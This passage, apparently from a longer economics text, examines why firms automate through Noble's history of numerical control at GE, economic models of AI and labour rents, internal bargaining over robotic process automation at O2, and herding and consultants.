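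In 1946, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, engineers at General Electric (GE) in Schenectady, New York, began work on a system called record-playback, which they demonstrated in 1947. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. The machine could then repeat them from the tape to within about a thousandth of an inch. Anyone who could machine the part could make the tape, so a shop needed no computer or programmer. GE's engineers still expected to save skilled labour, since a few good machinists could record tapes for many lower-paid operators.

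Numerical control began with John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan and persuaded the US Air Force to fund his idea in 1949. Much of the work went to MIT, which demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. A programmer uses the drawing to describe the part mathematically, works out the path of the cutting tool along as many as five axes, and breaks the path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a punched tape. The tape can be made without anyone first cutting the part by hand.

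Either system could produce an ordinary part, but they differed in who made the tape, which is what interested Noble. Erik Christenson, a consultant with Britain's Trades Union Congress, looked at automatic machine tools in 1968 and found that machinists had kept control of the work, and their usual pay, only where firms used record-playback or another form of manual programming. But he came across only six record-playback machines.

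### Why numerical control won

The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. Until 1953, Giddings and Lewis was the only machine builder interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955, the technology's promoters got the Air Force to change the specifications for its stockpile of machine tools. The Air Force agreed to pay for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its contractors' factories, including installation and maintenance, and it paid the contractors to learn how to use them. Machine builders' spending on research and development rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

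The cost condition, in which a firm compares a machine's full cost with that of a worker, matters much less when someone else pays. An aircraft company could take an expensive machine without hurting its profits, and machine builders competed on performance instead of price. Managers could therefore choose machines for reasons other than cost.

Several people at GE told Noble why managers preferred numerical control to record-playback. Earl Troup, of the company's Industrial Applications Group, said that record-playback let the machinist control speed and output, whereas numerical control gave that control to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on the project, said managers liked numerical control because there was "no need to get your hands dirty, or argue". Others remembered a visiting engineer who wanted a machine that would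 "do what I say, not what I do". John Dutcher, another GE engineer, had already designed an automatic grinder for Bethlehem Steel, which had complained that its operators decided how many rolls to finish in a day and would not do more.

A strike closed every GE plant in the country in January 1946 and ended in March with a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. Disputes over piece rates and faster machines went on for years in Schenectady, where machinists led the union. GE's engineers did not tell the union about record-playback. Still, Noble collected these remarks about 30 years after the events, and mostly from engineers rather than the managers who decided what to buy.

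The engineers also remembered more ordinary problems. The equipment contained about 200 electronic tubes, which put off factory managers. When a machinist used a template to guide the recording, the tape reproduced any errors in the template, and the recording and playback equipment added more. GE sold its controls only to machine builders, so the small shops that might have wanted record-playback never heard of it. Holmes ran out of money before he could fix the faults.

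Noble concedes that neither record-playback nor a machinist working by hand could make the parts the Air Force wanted, which were complicated, often made from difficult materials, and required a machine to move along four or five axes. He also accepts that numerical control promised bigger savings on templates and skilled labour, and that the subsidy attracted most of the firms. He writes that he emphasises control mainly because other accounts leave it out.

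That doesn't explain why nobody developed record-playback for everyone else. Noble says machinists could do more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs, and John Diebold, a management consultant and early writer on automation, thought the system was a very good solution for small batches. But the subsidy alone may explain it. GE stopped promoting record-playback after it accepted a multi-million-dollar order for numerical control equipment, and a company could follow an order of that size without distrusting machinists. The interviews are good evidence that some people in the industry wanted more control over machinists, but much weaker evidence that this changed what the industry chose.

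### The experiment at Lynn

General Electric expected the numerically controlled lathes at its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, to need so little skill that it paid their operators two grades below the operators of ordinary lathes. In practice, the operators had to correct for worn tools, rough castings and faulty tapes. Workers at the plant went on strike for 28 days in early 1965, and the operators won the higher grade.

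The lathes remained a bottleneck, with a lot of scrap and idle time. Operators could slow a machine down with a dial that overrode the programmed speed. One engineer drew up a plan to lock the dials, but GE never carried it out. Noble found that managers at some other plants did lock them and then had trouble getting good parts, because operators needed the dials to cut the metal accurately.

In 1968, GE instead tried giving workers more control. Its Pilot Program put 21 operators, working in three shifts, in charge of seven lathes without a foreman, and paid them a 10 percent bonus. They were to correct tapes, inspect the first part of each batch, do minor maintenance and help with scheduling. The company's negotiators asked the union whether hourly workers should be "button-pushers or responsible people". Morale improved, and absenteeism, turnover and scrap fell, but management ended the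 experiment after a few years.

GE's stated reason was that the union wanted to extend the programme to other parts of the plant, which would have meant paying the bonus to many more people. The union's business agent, a former shop steward in the programme, told Noble that the company was losing control over the workforce. Both explanations may be right. Comparing the bonus with the value of the reduced scrap and idle time would largely settle the question, but when the union asked for the starting figures in 1968, GE said it didn't have them.

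By the late 1970s, Lynn had newer machines with a built-in computer, on which an operator could edit the program. GE let only supervisors and programmers do so, and often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, a state-owned weapons factory in Norway with similar products and the same type of machines, operators edited programs all the time. One of the programmers there told Noble that "the operator knows best". (Kongsberg also had an unusually strong union.)

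Noble asked two shop managers in Connecticut why operators couldn't write their own programs, since many were fairly simple. The managers said operators lacked the knowledge. Noble pointed out that the operators probably already adjusted the speeds on ordinary machines, and that they could often read the tapes. The managers looked at each other, smiled, and admitted that they didn't want operators writing programs.

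### Small shops and other objections

In a letter to The New York Review of Books (1984), B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, objected that aerospace companies were not typical users of numerical control. He cited a trade association's estimate that about 90 percent of the machines were in job shops, which make small batches to order. In the tool and die trade, 90 percent of companies had fewer than 50 employees, and more than half had fewer than ten. These shops had bought numerical control because it suited batches of roughly 50 to 2,000 parts. Skilled handwork was still more economical for smaller batches, and special-purpose machines were for larger ones. Kuttner had never seen a shop adopt numerical control successfully without an experienced machinist in charge, and that machinist now planned the cuts as well as making them.

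The journalist James Fallows, whose review of the book had prompted the letter, replied with figures from a 1983 inventory by the trade magazine *American Machinist*. Plants with more than 100 employees held 60 percent of numerically controlled equipment, so shops with fewer than 50 could not have held close to 90 percent. But the same large plants also held 60 percent of all machine tools. By 1983, numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general, which counts against the view that it mainly served big companies with troublesome unions. Fallows accepted that small shops were catching up and that Kuttner's experience might become more typical.

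Neither man's figures show who wrote the programs. Kuttner is probably reliable on small shops, and he agreed that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting.

Some managers went much further than leaving a machinist in charge. Forrant (1996) describes plants where teams of workers helped decide on scheduling and hiring and directed the purchase of all new machinery for their areas. The plants' general managers credited part of their success to the machinists' say in how to do the work. Since these managers let machinists choose the machines, they were evidently not buying them to get rid of the machinists' influence.

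Historians disagreed about the book. According to the obituary *David F. Noble* (2011), Carroll Pursell expected it to become a classic. David Brody, a labour historian also interested in workers' control, called its approach dogmatic and pointed to a gap between the military's vision and corporate industry's. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but complained that the book neglected economic explanations of innovation.

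### Control as a way to save money

Noble anticipated the economist's reply that managers want control only because it raises profits, and he thought it explained too little. He wrote that a machine that stops workers from setting their own pace and a gun in the hands of a strike-breaker could look the same on a balance sheet, although they are plainly different ways to treat people. Economists have since treated control as a cost anyway, and their models at least lead to definite predictions.

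*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models an employer who can see whether a project succeeds but not who worked hard on it. The workers act one after another, and each sees whether the previous one made an effort. The employer can replace a worker with an AI that always makes an effort. The AI is no more productive than a person and its effort costs the same, so the employer's only reason to use it is that it doesn't need to be motivated.

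Without AI, the employer can set pay so that each worker shirks if the previous one did. This sounds like a bad arrangement, but it deters shirking, because the first person to slack off sets off everyone who comes after and makes success much less likely. If $p_k$ is the probability of success when $k$ people make an effort, and $c$ is the cost of effort to a worker, the smallest success bonus that keeps worker $i$ in a team of $n$ working is

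$$w_i=\frac{c}{p_n-p_{i-1}}$$

Suppose a team of three has a 10, 20, 40 or 90 percent chance of success when none, one, two or all of them make an effort, and effort costs each worker €100. The first worker's bonus is €125, the second's is €143 and the third's is €200. The third gets the most because no later worker can react to what the third does. The employer pays only if the project succeeds, so the expected cost is 90 percent of the total, or about €421.

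Replacing the last worker with AI saves an expected €180 and costs €100, a gain of €80 before counting the effect on the other workers. The AI works regardless of what they do, which makes shirking less risky for them. The company therefore has to raise their bonuses, which reduces the gain to €12.50.

| Whom the AI replaces | First worker's bonus | Second worker's bonus | Third worker's bonus | Expected total cost |
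|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €125 | €143 | €200 | €421 |
| First worker | – | €143 | €200 | €409 |
| Second worker | €200 | – | €200 | €460 |
| Third worker | €143 | €200 | – | €409 |
| First or third, by coin toss | €143 | €167 | €200 | €404 |

Replacing the second worker costs more than using no AI, because it cuts the link between the other two. The coin toss is cheapest because the second worker can't be sure that an AI comes next. Cheng and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. In a team of three, the employer never replaces the middle worker, the last worker is most at risk, and the employer does best to vary at random whom the AI replaces. The employer should sometimes leave AI capacity unused, and would prefer an AI that can shirk to one that can't.

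The model depends on workers not knowing whether the colleague before them is a person or an AI, which would be hard to arrange in most offices. Still, it shows that the simple control explanation is incomplete. Colleagues already keep an eye on each other, and an employer who replaces the best-paid worker to depend less on people may have to pay the remaining workers more.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, tested a related idea with US data. Some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, and economists call the difference a rent. A rent can arise because a union bargained for it, licensing rules limit who may do the job, or an employer who can't easily watch workers pays them enough to make them afraid of losing the job. Extra pay for danger, unpleasant conditions or scarce skills doesn't count as a rent.

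A firm compares the machine with the full wage, including the rent. Let $w$ be what a worker could earn elsewhere, $\mu w$ the actual wage, and $m$ the cost of a machine that does the same work. The firm gains from automating, but the economy as a whole loses, when

$$w<m<\mu w$$

If a clerk earns €27 an hour but could earn only €20 elsewhere, and software does the same work for €24, the firm saves €3 an hour by replacing the clerk. The economy loses €4, because it spends €24 to free up a person whose work elsewhere is worth €20.

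Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad, and estimated what share of each group's tasks firms had automated between 1980 and 2016. They inferred the share from how much routine work the group did and from the spread of robots, specialised software and machinery in its industries. When a group's share was 10 percentage points higher, its average wage fell by about 20 percent relative to other groups. Within groups, workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay lost the most, as one would expect if firms had automated the jobs with the largest rents (pay above what the workers could earn elsewhere).

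They estimate that these jobs had paid about 35 percent more than the workers could earn elsewhere, with individual estimates between 19 and 45 percent. Unpleasant working conditions seem to explain only part of the difference. When the economists used a 1977 survey of working conditions to remove the pay that compensated for them, one of their estimates fell from 37 to 28 percent. Automation also pushed people out of jobs that workers rarely quit, which suggests that workers had liked those jobs. Industries with higher rents automated more.

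By these estimates, automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between the groups since 1980, and about a fifth of that comes from lost rents. Lower costs raised productivity by about 3 percent over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the gain. The productivity figures are less certain because they are based on the assumption that all automation cut costs by 30 percent, a number taken from research on industrial robots.

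If the estimates are roughly right, American firms often automated work that people could have done at a lower cost to the economy. This fits Noble's view, but managers who considered only the wage bill, and not control, would have automated the same jobs.

### How to tell control from cost

Much of the obvious evidence fits both a desire for control and a desire to cut costs. A firm that automates after a strike may want revenge, or it may expect more strikes and be counting what they would cost. When workers deliberately limit their pace, output per hour falls, so a manager who only wants cheaper parts also has a reason to end the practice.

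In an experiment, researchers could offer managers two systems with the same price and output, one that operators program and one that only office staff can program, and then raise the price of the second until managers switch to the first. The extra amount managers are willing to pay for the second system would measure how much they value control, provided they expect the same wages and the same number of stoppages with either system.

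This view can also be tested on machines that a firm already owns, because the purchase price no longer matters. If a trial shows that letting operators edit programs adds more in output than it costs in training and higher pay, and the firm locks the controls anyway, cost can't explain the decision. GE's experiment at Lynn could have been such a trial if the company had kept, or shared, its figures on scrap and idle time.

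Who pays for the control also matters. The owner of a ten-person shop who buys an unprofitable machine to control a machinist personally bears the loss. A salaried manager doesn't, and one whose customer reimburses the cost has even less reason to hold back. The desire for control should therefore drive automation most at firms like the Air Force's contractors and least in shops like those Kuttner knew. The two accounts roughly fit this pattern, although the contractors also needed parts that a small shop never had to make.

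Wage data could help test this view if researchers compared jobs with equal rents, meaning pay above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Some well-paid workers set their own pace, while others work at the speed of a conveyor belt. If firms automated the self-paced jobs sooner, even after researchers accounted for slower output and the price of the machines, a desire for control would be the likelier reason.

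## The view that automation reflects bargaining inside the firm

On the bargaining view, departments compete over automation, and the technology a company adopts reflects who had influence at the time. Managers have separate budgets, targets and careers, so a machine that helps one of them can create problems for another. Explanations based on return and on control instead treat management as a single decision maker.

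The €100,000 invoice software from the first example had a net present value of about €11,900 for the accounts department. If the IT department has to spend €8,000 a year to keep the software running, and nobody charges that to accounts, the net present value for the whole company is about −€8,000. The head of accounts still has a reason to propose the project, and the head of IT has a reason to object. Conversely, software that would save the purchasing department a lot of work may never find a sponsor if it costs accounts more than it saves there.

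Departments can also want different things from the same machine. A research and development department has an interest in technical sophistication, as the textbook *A Framework for Organisational Analysis* points out. The production staff who run it every day may prefer a simpler machine.

Sponsors don't put such motives in a business case, so researchers have to ask the people who took part. Robert Thomas, a professor of organisational studies at MIT, complained in *The Politics of Technological Change* (1988) that researchers had paid little attention to how companies select new technology. As a result, he wrote, some theorists assumed that managers were rational and others assumed that they weren't.

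### Thomas's study of four manufacturers

With a grant from the National Science Foundation for 1989 to 1991, Thomas set out to compare technological changes at four American manufacturers with one another and with each company's official policy. Thomas (1994), in *What Machines Can't Do*, reports on an aircraft maker, a computer company, an aluminium producer and a car maker. He interviewed nearly 300 people, including top executives, engineers, workers and union representatives. (A separate paper, *Technological choice* (1988), deals with consulting unions about new technology.)

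Thomas divides each case into three stages. People choose between technologies, then decide the design, size and cost of the one they pick, and finally put it to work.

One of the three cases at the aircraft company is a flexible machining system. In this system, a central computer controls a group of machine tools and the movement of parts between them, so the group can switch from one part to another with little resetting.

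The system's supporters first had to define the problem it would solve, a part of the story Thomas calls "Symptoms Versus Causes". Each diagnosis favours a different remedy, so whoever persuades the others of a diagnosis also rules out most of the alternatives. When parts reach the assembly line late, engineers who blame slow machines will want new machine tools. A production manager who blames poor scheduling may want only a better planning routine, and a supervisor who thinks there are too few machinists will want to hire.

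The next task was to make the projected return high enough for approval, which Thomas calls "Finessing the ROI" (return on investment). The €500,000 robot cell discussed earlier missed a hurdle rate of 25 percent by only about €34,000. Its supporters could close that gap by assuming that the cell will last eleven years instead of eight, by charging €35,000 of the installation to the maintenance budget, or by adding €11,000 a year for reduced scrap. The new figure might be more accurate than the old one, since firms often omit benefits that are hard to measure. But a sponsor who already wants the cell will look for changes that raise the return and stop looking once it is high enough.

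After that, the supporters pitched the system to the people who could approve it. Thomas places the calculation of the return in this second stage, after the choice between technologies is over. If that order is common, a business case is poor evidence of why a company preferred one technology to another. It can still stop a project that would fail under any plausible assumption. A robot cell with half the yearly saving would miss the hurdle by about €267,000, and none of the three changes would come close to closing that gap.

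Supporters of the company's robotized assembly cell, by contrast, sought help outside the company rather than from their colleagues. When they settled the design, they had to prevent a fight over territory, which Thomas calls a "range war", and he describes the result as the "least common denominator". A design that offends no department has to leave alone any task that a department considers its own, which may include the tasks where automation would save the most.

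The third case concerns shop-programmable machine tools, which let people on the shop floor write the programs. A flexible machining system instead shifts decisions towards the central computer and the engineers who maintain it. The same company therefore automated metal cutting in two ways that gave influence to different people. Noble's theory that managers automate to take control away from machinists fits the flexible machining system much better than the shop-programmable tools. Cost may explain part of the difference, because a large linked system and a stand-alone machine suit different parts and batch sizes.

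Thomas gives both an official and an unofficial account of how people at the computer company chose the technology. The technology's supporters built a movement through networking, and an external threat and new products gave them opportunities. At the car maker, people contested the design until they found "a language of common interests". Thomas calls the aluminium producer's case "collaborative change", so bargaining doesn't have to be hostile.

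All four companies were successful, so internal politics had evidently not prevented them from doing well. They were also taking part in a joint programme with MIT, and companies that let researchers in may be less political than others, or at least more relaxed about their politics. Interviews are also weak evidence here, because people who lost an argument are inclined to blame politics, while those who won will credit their own better analysis.

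### Accountants with preferences of their own

A finance department should limit how far a sponsor can stretch the figures. That works only if the accountants don't mind which project wins.

*How Management Accountants Purposefully Create Cash Flow Forecasts in Capital Budgeting* (Wouters and Stadtherr, 2024) describes two investment decisions at a car maker. In both, management accountants already favoured an option and deliberately made choices that helped it, sometimes on their own initiative and sometimes to counteract someone else's push. The study lasted about three years, and the junior researcher worked almost full-time in a department of about 200 of these accountants, who prepare figures for the company's own managers. Because he did much the same work as his colleagues, he could see which assumptions were available to them, which ones they chose, and what they wanted the forecast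 to support.

Accountants need information from local managers, who may become less helpful if an accountant keeps undermining their proposals. Wouters and Stadtherr cite earlier research suggesting that accountants may support local managers' projects to build or protect these relationships. But accountants also depend on senior managers at headquarters, who may prefer a different project. A forecast may therefore favor the project preferred by the managers whose goodwill the accountant needs more.

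The accountants weren't necessarily working against the company. Some people bias a forecast because they believe the investment is good, and they may be right. Wouters and Stadtherr suggest that motivated reasoning plays a part, meaning that people who want a particular conclusion look for and interpret information in ways that lead to it.

The study covers the development of new cars, where forecasts are especially uncertain, at a single company that also paid for the junior researcher's employment. An accountant has less freedom to shape the figures for ordinary invoice software, because the number of invoices and the price of a licence are easy to check, but has more with an AI agent. In the earlier example of a firm with 60,000 invoices a year, the agent was worth buying at an error rate of 2 percent but not at 3 percent. An accountant with only a vendor's claim and a short pilot as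 evidence could defend either number.

### What headquarters does when it can't trust the reports

Senior managers know that divisions slant their reports. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2021) examines how this affects what a company automates.

The model company has a stable division, whose conditions everyone knows, and an uncertain division, whose conditions only its manager can observe. The company has to make one decision that affects both, such as how to design a product or set prices. Headquarters thinks the manager cares too much about the uncertain division. It can make the decision itself after listening to the manager, or delegate it to the manager. In either case, headquarters decides which division's tasks to automate.

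The manager's report is what economists call cheap talk, because it costs nothing to make and headquarters can't verify it. A simplified example shows the difficulty. Let $x$ be the change that would suit the uncertain division, anywhere between −10 and 10 with equal probability. The stable division wants no change. If the company makes a change of $d$, its loss is

$$L=a_0\,d^2+a_1\,(d-x)^2$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ measure how much a poor fit hurts the stable and the uncertain division. Headquarters would like to choose

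$$d=\frac{a_1}{a_0+a_1}\,x$$

If both divisions are equally sensitive, this is half of what the uncertain division needs. A manager who cares only about that division and needs a change of 4 would therefore ask for 8. Headquarters expects this and stops believing exact numbers, so only vague reports remain credible. When the division needs a large increase, headquarters can learn only that $x$ lies between about 1.7 and 10.

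Now suppose that automation makes a division's work steadier, so a poor fit does half as much damage there. The company can afford to automate one division.

| Who makes the decision | Loss avoided by automating the uncertain division | Loss avoided by automating the stable division |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 36% | 30% |
| The manager | 0% | 50% |

If the manager decides, the uncertain division always gets exactly what it needs, and the stable division bears the whole loss. Automating the stable division protects it from the manager's bias. If headquarters decides, the biggest problem is that it doesn't know $x$, and automating the uncertain division reduces the resulting loss.

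Dogan and colleagues reach the same result in their fuller model. Delegation leads to more automation in the stable division and less in the uncertain one, and centralisation does the reverse. If the uncertain division does the work that needs judgement, a centralised company may automate skilled tasks before routine ones. Two companies could therefore buy the same technology, with the same efficiency gains, and use it to automate the work of quite different employees.

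Automation also changes how closely the aims of headquarters and the manager match. In a centralised company, headquarters pays less attention to the uncertain division once that division is automated, so the manager has more reason to exaggerate and the reports become less informative. In the example, the vaguest report now covers values from about 1 to 10. In a company that delegates, automating the stable division brings headquarters' wishes closer to the manager's.

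The full model predicts that as a company becomes able to automate more, headquarters will be more likely to take decisions back from managers and will have less need to use pay to align managers' interests with its own. Managers lose authority because the company has automated the work below them, even though it has not automated their own jobs. Managers who foresee this have a reason to oppose automation that would make their division more efficient.

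In the model, the manager has no say in what the company automates, but Thomas's interviews suggest that people below the top have a lot of say, since they define the problem and prepare the figures. The model also leaves out rivalry between departments that report to the same executive, which was the main conflict at Telefónica O2.

### The back office and the IT department at O2

Wayne Butterfield's back office tried its first software robot in 2010 without telling the IT department, whose staff distrusted this kind of software. They thought it was screen scraping, in which a program records a user copying data from one screen to another and then repeats the steps. Such programs failed if anyone touched the screen while they were running. Even a director at Blue Prism, which sold the robots, told Lacity and colleagues that IT architects had been right to hate screen scraping.

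Blue Prism's product worked differently, but IT's worry was reasonable because staff in other departments had been writing small programs that nobody supported and often needed attention. Butterfield said his colleagues in technology pictured "keyboard warriors in darkened rooms". In a blog post for SSON, a network for managers of shared services and outsourcing, he called the doubters the "screen scrape is wrong" brigade and said they had been the technology's biggest critics within Telefónica.

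O2 held a formal tender only after the trials, when Blue Prism was already the obvious choice. Five of the six responses offered business process management systems, the kind of software that IT already had and that had just lost the financial comparison. As with the flexible machining system, much of the argument was over before the formal comparison began.

The back office also became able to automate processes without waiting for IT's developers. Two of its employees, who had never automated a process before, took a week's course and worked beside a Blue Prism consultant for about a month. Within about 12 weeks, they could automate processes almost without help. By early 2015, they and a third colleague who joined later had automated 15 core processes, which made up about 35 percent of back-office transactions. IT eventually accepted the software and added it to the technology it offered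 the rest of the company.

An outsourcing company in India had more to lose than IT. It did most of O2's back-office work, and O2 paid it largely by the hour. O2 asked the company to do the automation on its behalf, on terms that would benefit both sides. The company considered this for six months, then declined. Under the existing contract, it could no longer bill for the hours that robots saved. O2 went ahead without it, and by 2015 the company had about 250 people on the remaining back-office work, where it would otherwise have needed nearly 500. It kept most of O2's email and web chat work.

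At O2, the department that broke the rules won, and researchers were likely to find such a case. Lacity and Willcocks (2021) say in *Becoming Strategic with Intelligent Automation* that they began their research with known successes, which would have excluded a back office whose IT department switched off the robot on the first day. When they later looked for failures, with help from software vendors and consultants, they found companies where employees had sabotaged the software in response to bad personnel policies, and others that had a few successful projects but never spread the software through the company. Bargaining evidently continues after approval, because people who had no say in a decision can still make it fail.

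### Whether cost settles the direction anyway

An economist could accept that bargaining inside the firm affects automation and still consider the effect minor. Departments may quarrel over which supplier to use and delay a project by two years, but on this view the firm will eventually adopt the cheaper technology. Cost would then determine the direction of automation, even if politics shaped the details and timing.

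The O2 case partly supports this objection. Blue Prism's software had a projected advantage of nearly £1 million over three years, but that figure left out the cost of the back office's own staff. If the three employees each cost £50,000 a year, including them would add £450,000 and still leave an advantage of more than £500,000. The departmental budget made the advantage look larger than it was, but the company probably still chose the cheaper option.

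But a company can compare the costs only of options that somebody has put forward. If IT had kept Blue Prism out, O2 would have had to choose between leaving the work to people and using an in-house system with no expected net benefit over three years, and it might well have automated nothing. The numbers that settled the argument existed only because Butterfield had gone ahead with his trial.

The objection also assumes that each technology has a cost the company could know in advance. Ettlie and Penner-Hahn, in *Adoption Complexity and Economies of Scope for New Process Technology in Manufacturing*, studied 39 American plants that made durable goods. Some plants justified their new equipment by a single goal and others by many. Those that bought flexible manufacturing systems did not automatically become more flexible. The value of such a system depends partly on how people use it after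 the purchase. A department that wanted the system will probably try harder to make it work than one that had it imposed, so bargaining can change the return.

Cost limits what bargaining inside the firm can achieve. If one option is far cheaper under any reasonable assumption, a department can delay it but will struggle to block it permanently, at least if the company has strong competitors. Bargaining matters most when the options are close in cost or the estimates are uncertain. Researchers could measure its influence by studying reorganisations that move an automation budget from one department to another while prices and wages stay the same. If companies then bought much the same technology as before, the economic view that cost drives automation would be largely right.

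Timing matters too, because a five-year delay in automation can let a clerk five years from retirement keep the job until then. Leslie Willcocks, one of the researchers who studied O2, said in Outsourcing Journal's *The IT Function and RPA* that 13 detailed case studies had found considerable benefits from software robots, but that companies had been surprisingly slow to adopt them.

The details of how a company automates can also matter. The aircraft company's flexible machining system and its shop-programmable tools both automated metal cutting, but they differed in whether people on the shop floor wrote the programs. A chart of falling labour costs might not show this difference, but managers and machinists at General Electric had fought over it for decades.

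## The view that firms follow rivals, investors and consultants

Another view is that executives automate because their rivals do, or because investors, board members and advisers expect it, and that someone writes the business case afterwards. Such outside pressure could explain why thousands of companies start to want the same technology in the same year. Bargaining between departments can't easily explain this, because it happens all the time.

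In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary and that he expected most other companies to reach the same conclusion within a year (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, *The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026). Another chief executive might think Dorsey knew something about AI that she didn't. She might worry that her shareholders would ask why she hadn't cut jobs too. Or she might expect a competitor with half the payroll to undercut her prices. Each of these reasons could lead her to automate, but testing each one requires different evidence.

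### Copying when nobody knows what works

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that organisations that don't understand a technology well, or aren't sure what they want from it, copy others they consider successful. Copying makes organisations more alike without necessarily making them more efficient.

Managers can also have career reasons to copy. A manager whose project fails looks less incompetent if the whole industry fails too, because the failure can be put down to bad luck. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models this idea, with managers who ignore what they know to resemble their peers.

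Copying can be perfectly sensible, though, if other firms have useful information. Suppose an AI system pays off either for every firm in an industry or for none, with equal probability, and a pilot gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. The firms decide one after another. Each can see whether the earlier ones bought the system but not how their pilots went, and relies on its own pilot if the other evidence is evenly balanced. The first two firms buy, so the third can infer that both had good pilots. Then its own pilot goes badly. The odds that the system pays off are now

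$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=\frac{7}{3}$$

which is a probability of 70 percent. The third firm should buy the system, against the evidence of its own pilot.

The fourth firm should do the same, and so should every later firm, up to the fortieth. But because these firms would buy regardless of their own pilot results, forty buyers are no better evidence than two. In this example, the industry settles on the wrong choice about 16 percent of the time, and almost every firm then makes the same mistake. A firm that trusts only its own pilot is wrong 30 percent of the time. If all forty firms had published their pilot results, the risk of a wrong choice would be below 1 percent.

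Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch analysed herds of this kind in 1992 and called them informational cascades. These cascades are fragile because one credible report of a failure can outweigh the little evidence that started them.

The argument also depends on the firms being alike. In the earlier invoice example, an AI agent was worth buying for a firm with 60,000 invoices a year but not for one with 40,000. The smaller firm would learn little from the larger one's purchase, and might wrongly conclude that it should buy an agent too.

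Researchers could check whether companies ask how a rival's project turned out before they copy it, and whether they stop copying when the results are bad. Executives who follow a rival for information should want to know the results, while those who only want to avoid blame just need to know that the rival has a project.

### Reengineering in the 1990s

Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor at MIT, started one of the largest management fashions of the century with his 1990 Harvard Business Review article *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate*. He thought companies were wasting their computers by using them to speed up procedures designed for paper, and that they should instead redesign the whole process from scratch. This approach became known as business process reengineering.

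One of his main examples was invoice processing at Ford. In the early 1980s, the company's North American accounts payable department had more than 500 employees, and managers hoped that new computer systems would let them cut about a fifth of those jobs. Then they looked at Mazda, in which Ford owned a stake, and found five people doing the same work. Even allowing for Mazda being a much smaller company, Ford's department seemed five times as big as it needed to be.

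Ford's clerks spent most of their time on mismatches between the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice, so Ford got rid of the invoice. Buyers entered each order in a database, a clerk at the loading dock checked whether the delivery matched, and the computer then arranged the payment. Headcount in the department fell by 75 percent.

This was copying done well, because Ford could examine what Mazda did and adjust for the differences between the companies. Without that adjustment, comparing Ford's 500 people with Mazda's five exaggerated the gap twentyfold.

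Many later adopters had much less evidence to guide them. *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993), by Hammer and James Champy, became a bestseller. Champy was chairman of CSC Index, a consulting firm that sold reengineering projects. In the book, he and Hammer estimated that 50 to 70 percent of companies that tried reengineering did not get the dramatic results they wanted.

Thomas Davenport, one of the first people to write about reengineering, turned against it in *The Fad That Forgot People* (1995). He blamed an alliance of top managers, big consulting firms and computer vendors, who all stood to gain from large projects. He also complained that reengineering had become a name for layoffs. He cited a 1994 survey by CSC Index in which about two-thirds of 99 completed projects had mediocre, marginal or failed results.

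These failure rates are less damning than they sound because they measure results against very ambitious goals. A project that promised to save 75 percent and saved 15 percent could still have been worth doing. A project that will probably fail can also be worth trying if success would be as large as Ford's. But a company that wanted to repeat Ford's success had to know whether its own clerks spent most of their time on mismatches, and it couldn't learn that from Ford's headcount.

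### What consultants do and how they earn money

Consultants often begin a project by interviewing staff, following the work from desk to desk and looking for delays and duplicated steps. They then compare the client with other companies. If a client's clerks cost €3 per invoice and the cheapest quarter of similar firms spend €2, a client with 60,000 invoices a year seems to be overspending by €60,000, although the difference may instead arise because its suppliers send messier invoices. The consultants use this gap to make a business case for new software or a new process, and they increasingly help to put the change into practice.

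Consultants also carry ideas between competitors. This can spread useful knowledge, as when Ford studied Mazda, but a client can mistake the choices of five firms with the same adviser for five independent judgements.

Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, note that strategy consultants usually take on specific projects and bill by the hour. An hourly fee rewards long projects and follow-on work, whether or not the client saves anything. A fixed price would reward finishing early, and a share of the savings would favor savings that are easy to count, such as wages, over better decisions or fewer defects. In their survey of 37 current and former consultants, 39 percent said their projects used cost reduction as a measure of success, and 26 percent said revenue growth. Some projects had no formal measure.

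Managers who hire consultants can also gain personally from a project, for example by winning kudos inside the company. Source Global Research, which analyses the consulting industry, thinks that a project's perceived value depends at least as much on these personal gains as on what the company gains.

Critics often accuse managers of hiring consultants to approve what they have already decided. Of the 70 academics Bijnens and colleagues surveyed, 64 percent agreed that consultants' main role is usually to help managers carry out tough decisions, such as layoffs, by reducing resistance and lending legitimacy. So did 52 percent of the consultants surveyed. One consultant wrote that their recommendations are often ideas employees already had, and that consultants help by presenting them coherently to the people who decide. In that case, a consultant gets decision-makers to consider an engineer's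 proposal that they otherwise would not, which is closer to bargaining inside the firm than to outside pressure.

### What happened to Belgian firms that hired consultants

Consultancies rarely reveal their clients, so researchers long had mostly anecdotes. But Belgian firms must report their sales to each business customer for value-added tax. Bijnens and colleagues used these records for 2002 to 2023 to find every Belgian client of ten large strategy consultancies. They looked for firms whose spending on consultants jumped to at least three times its average over the previous three years, and by at least €50,000. On average, these firms spent about €600,000 more in the year of the jump, or 3 percent of their wage bill, and most soon stopped hiring consultants.

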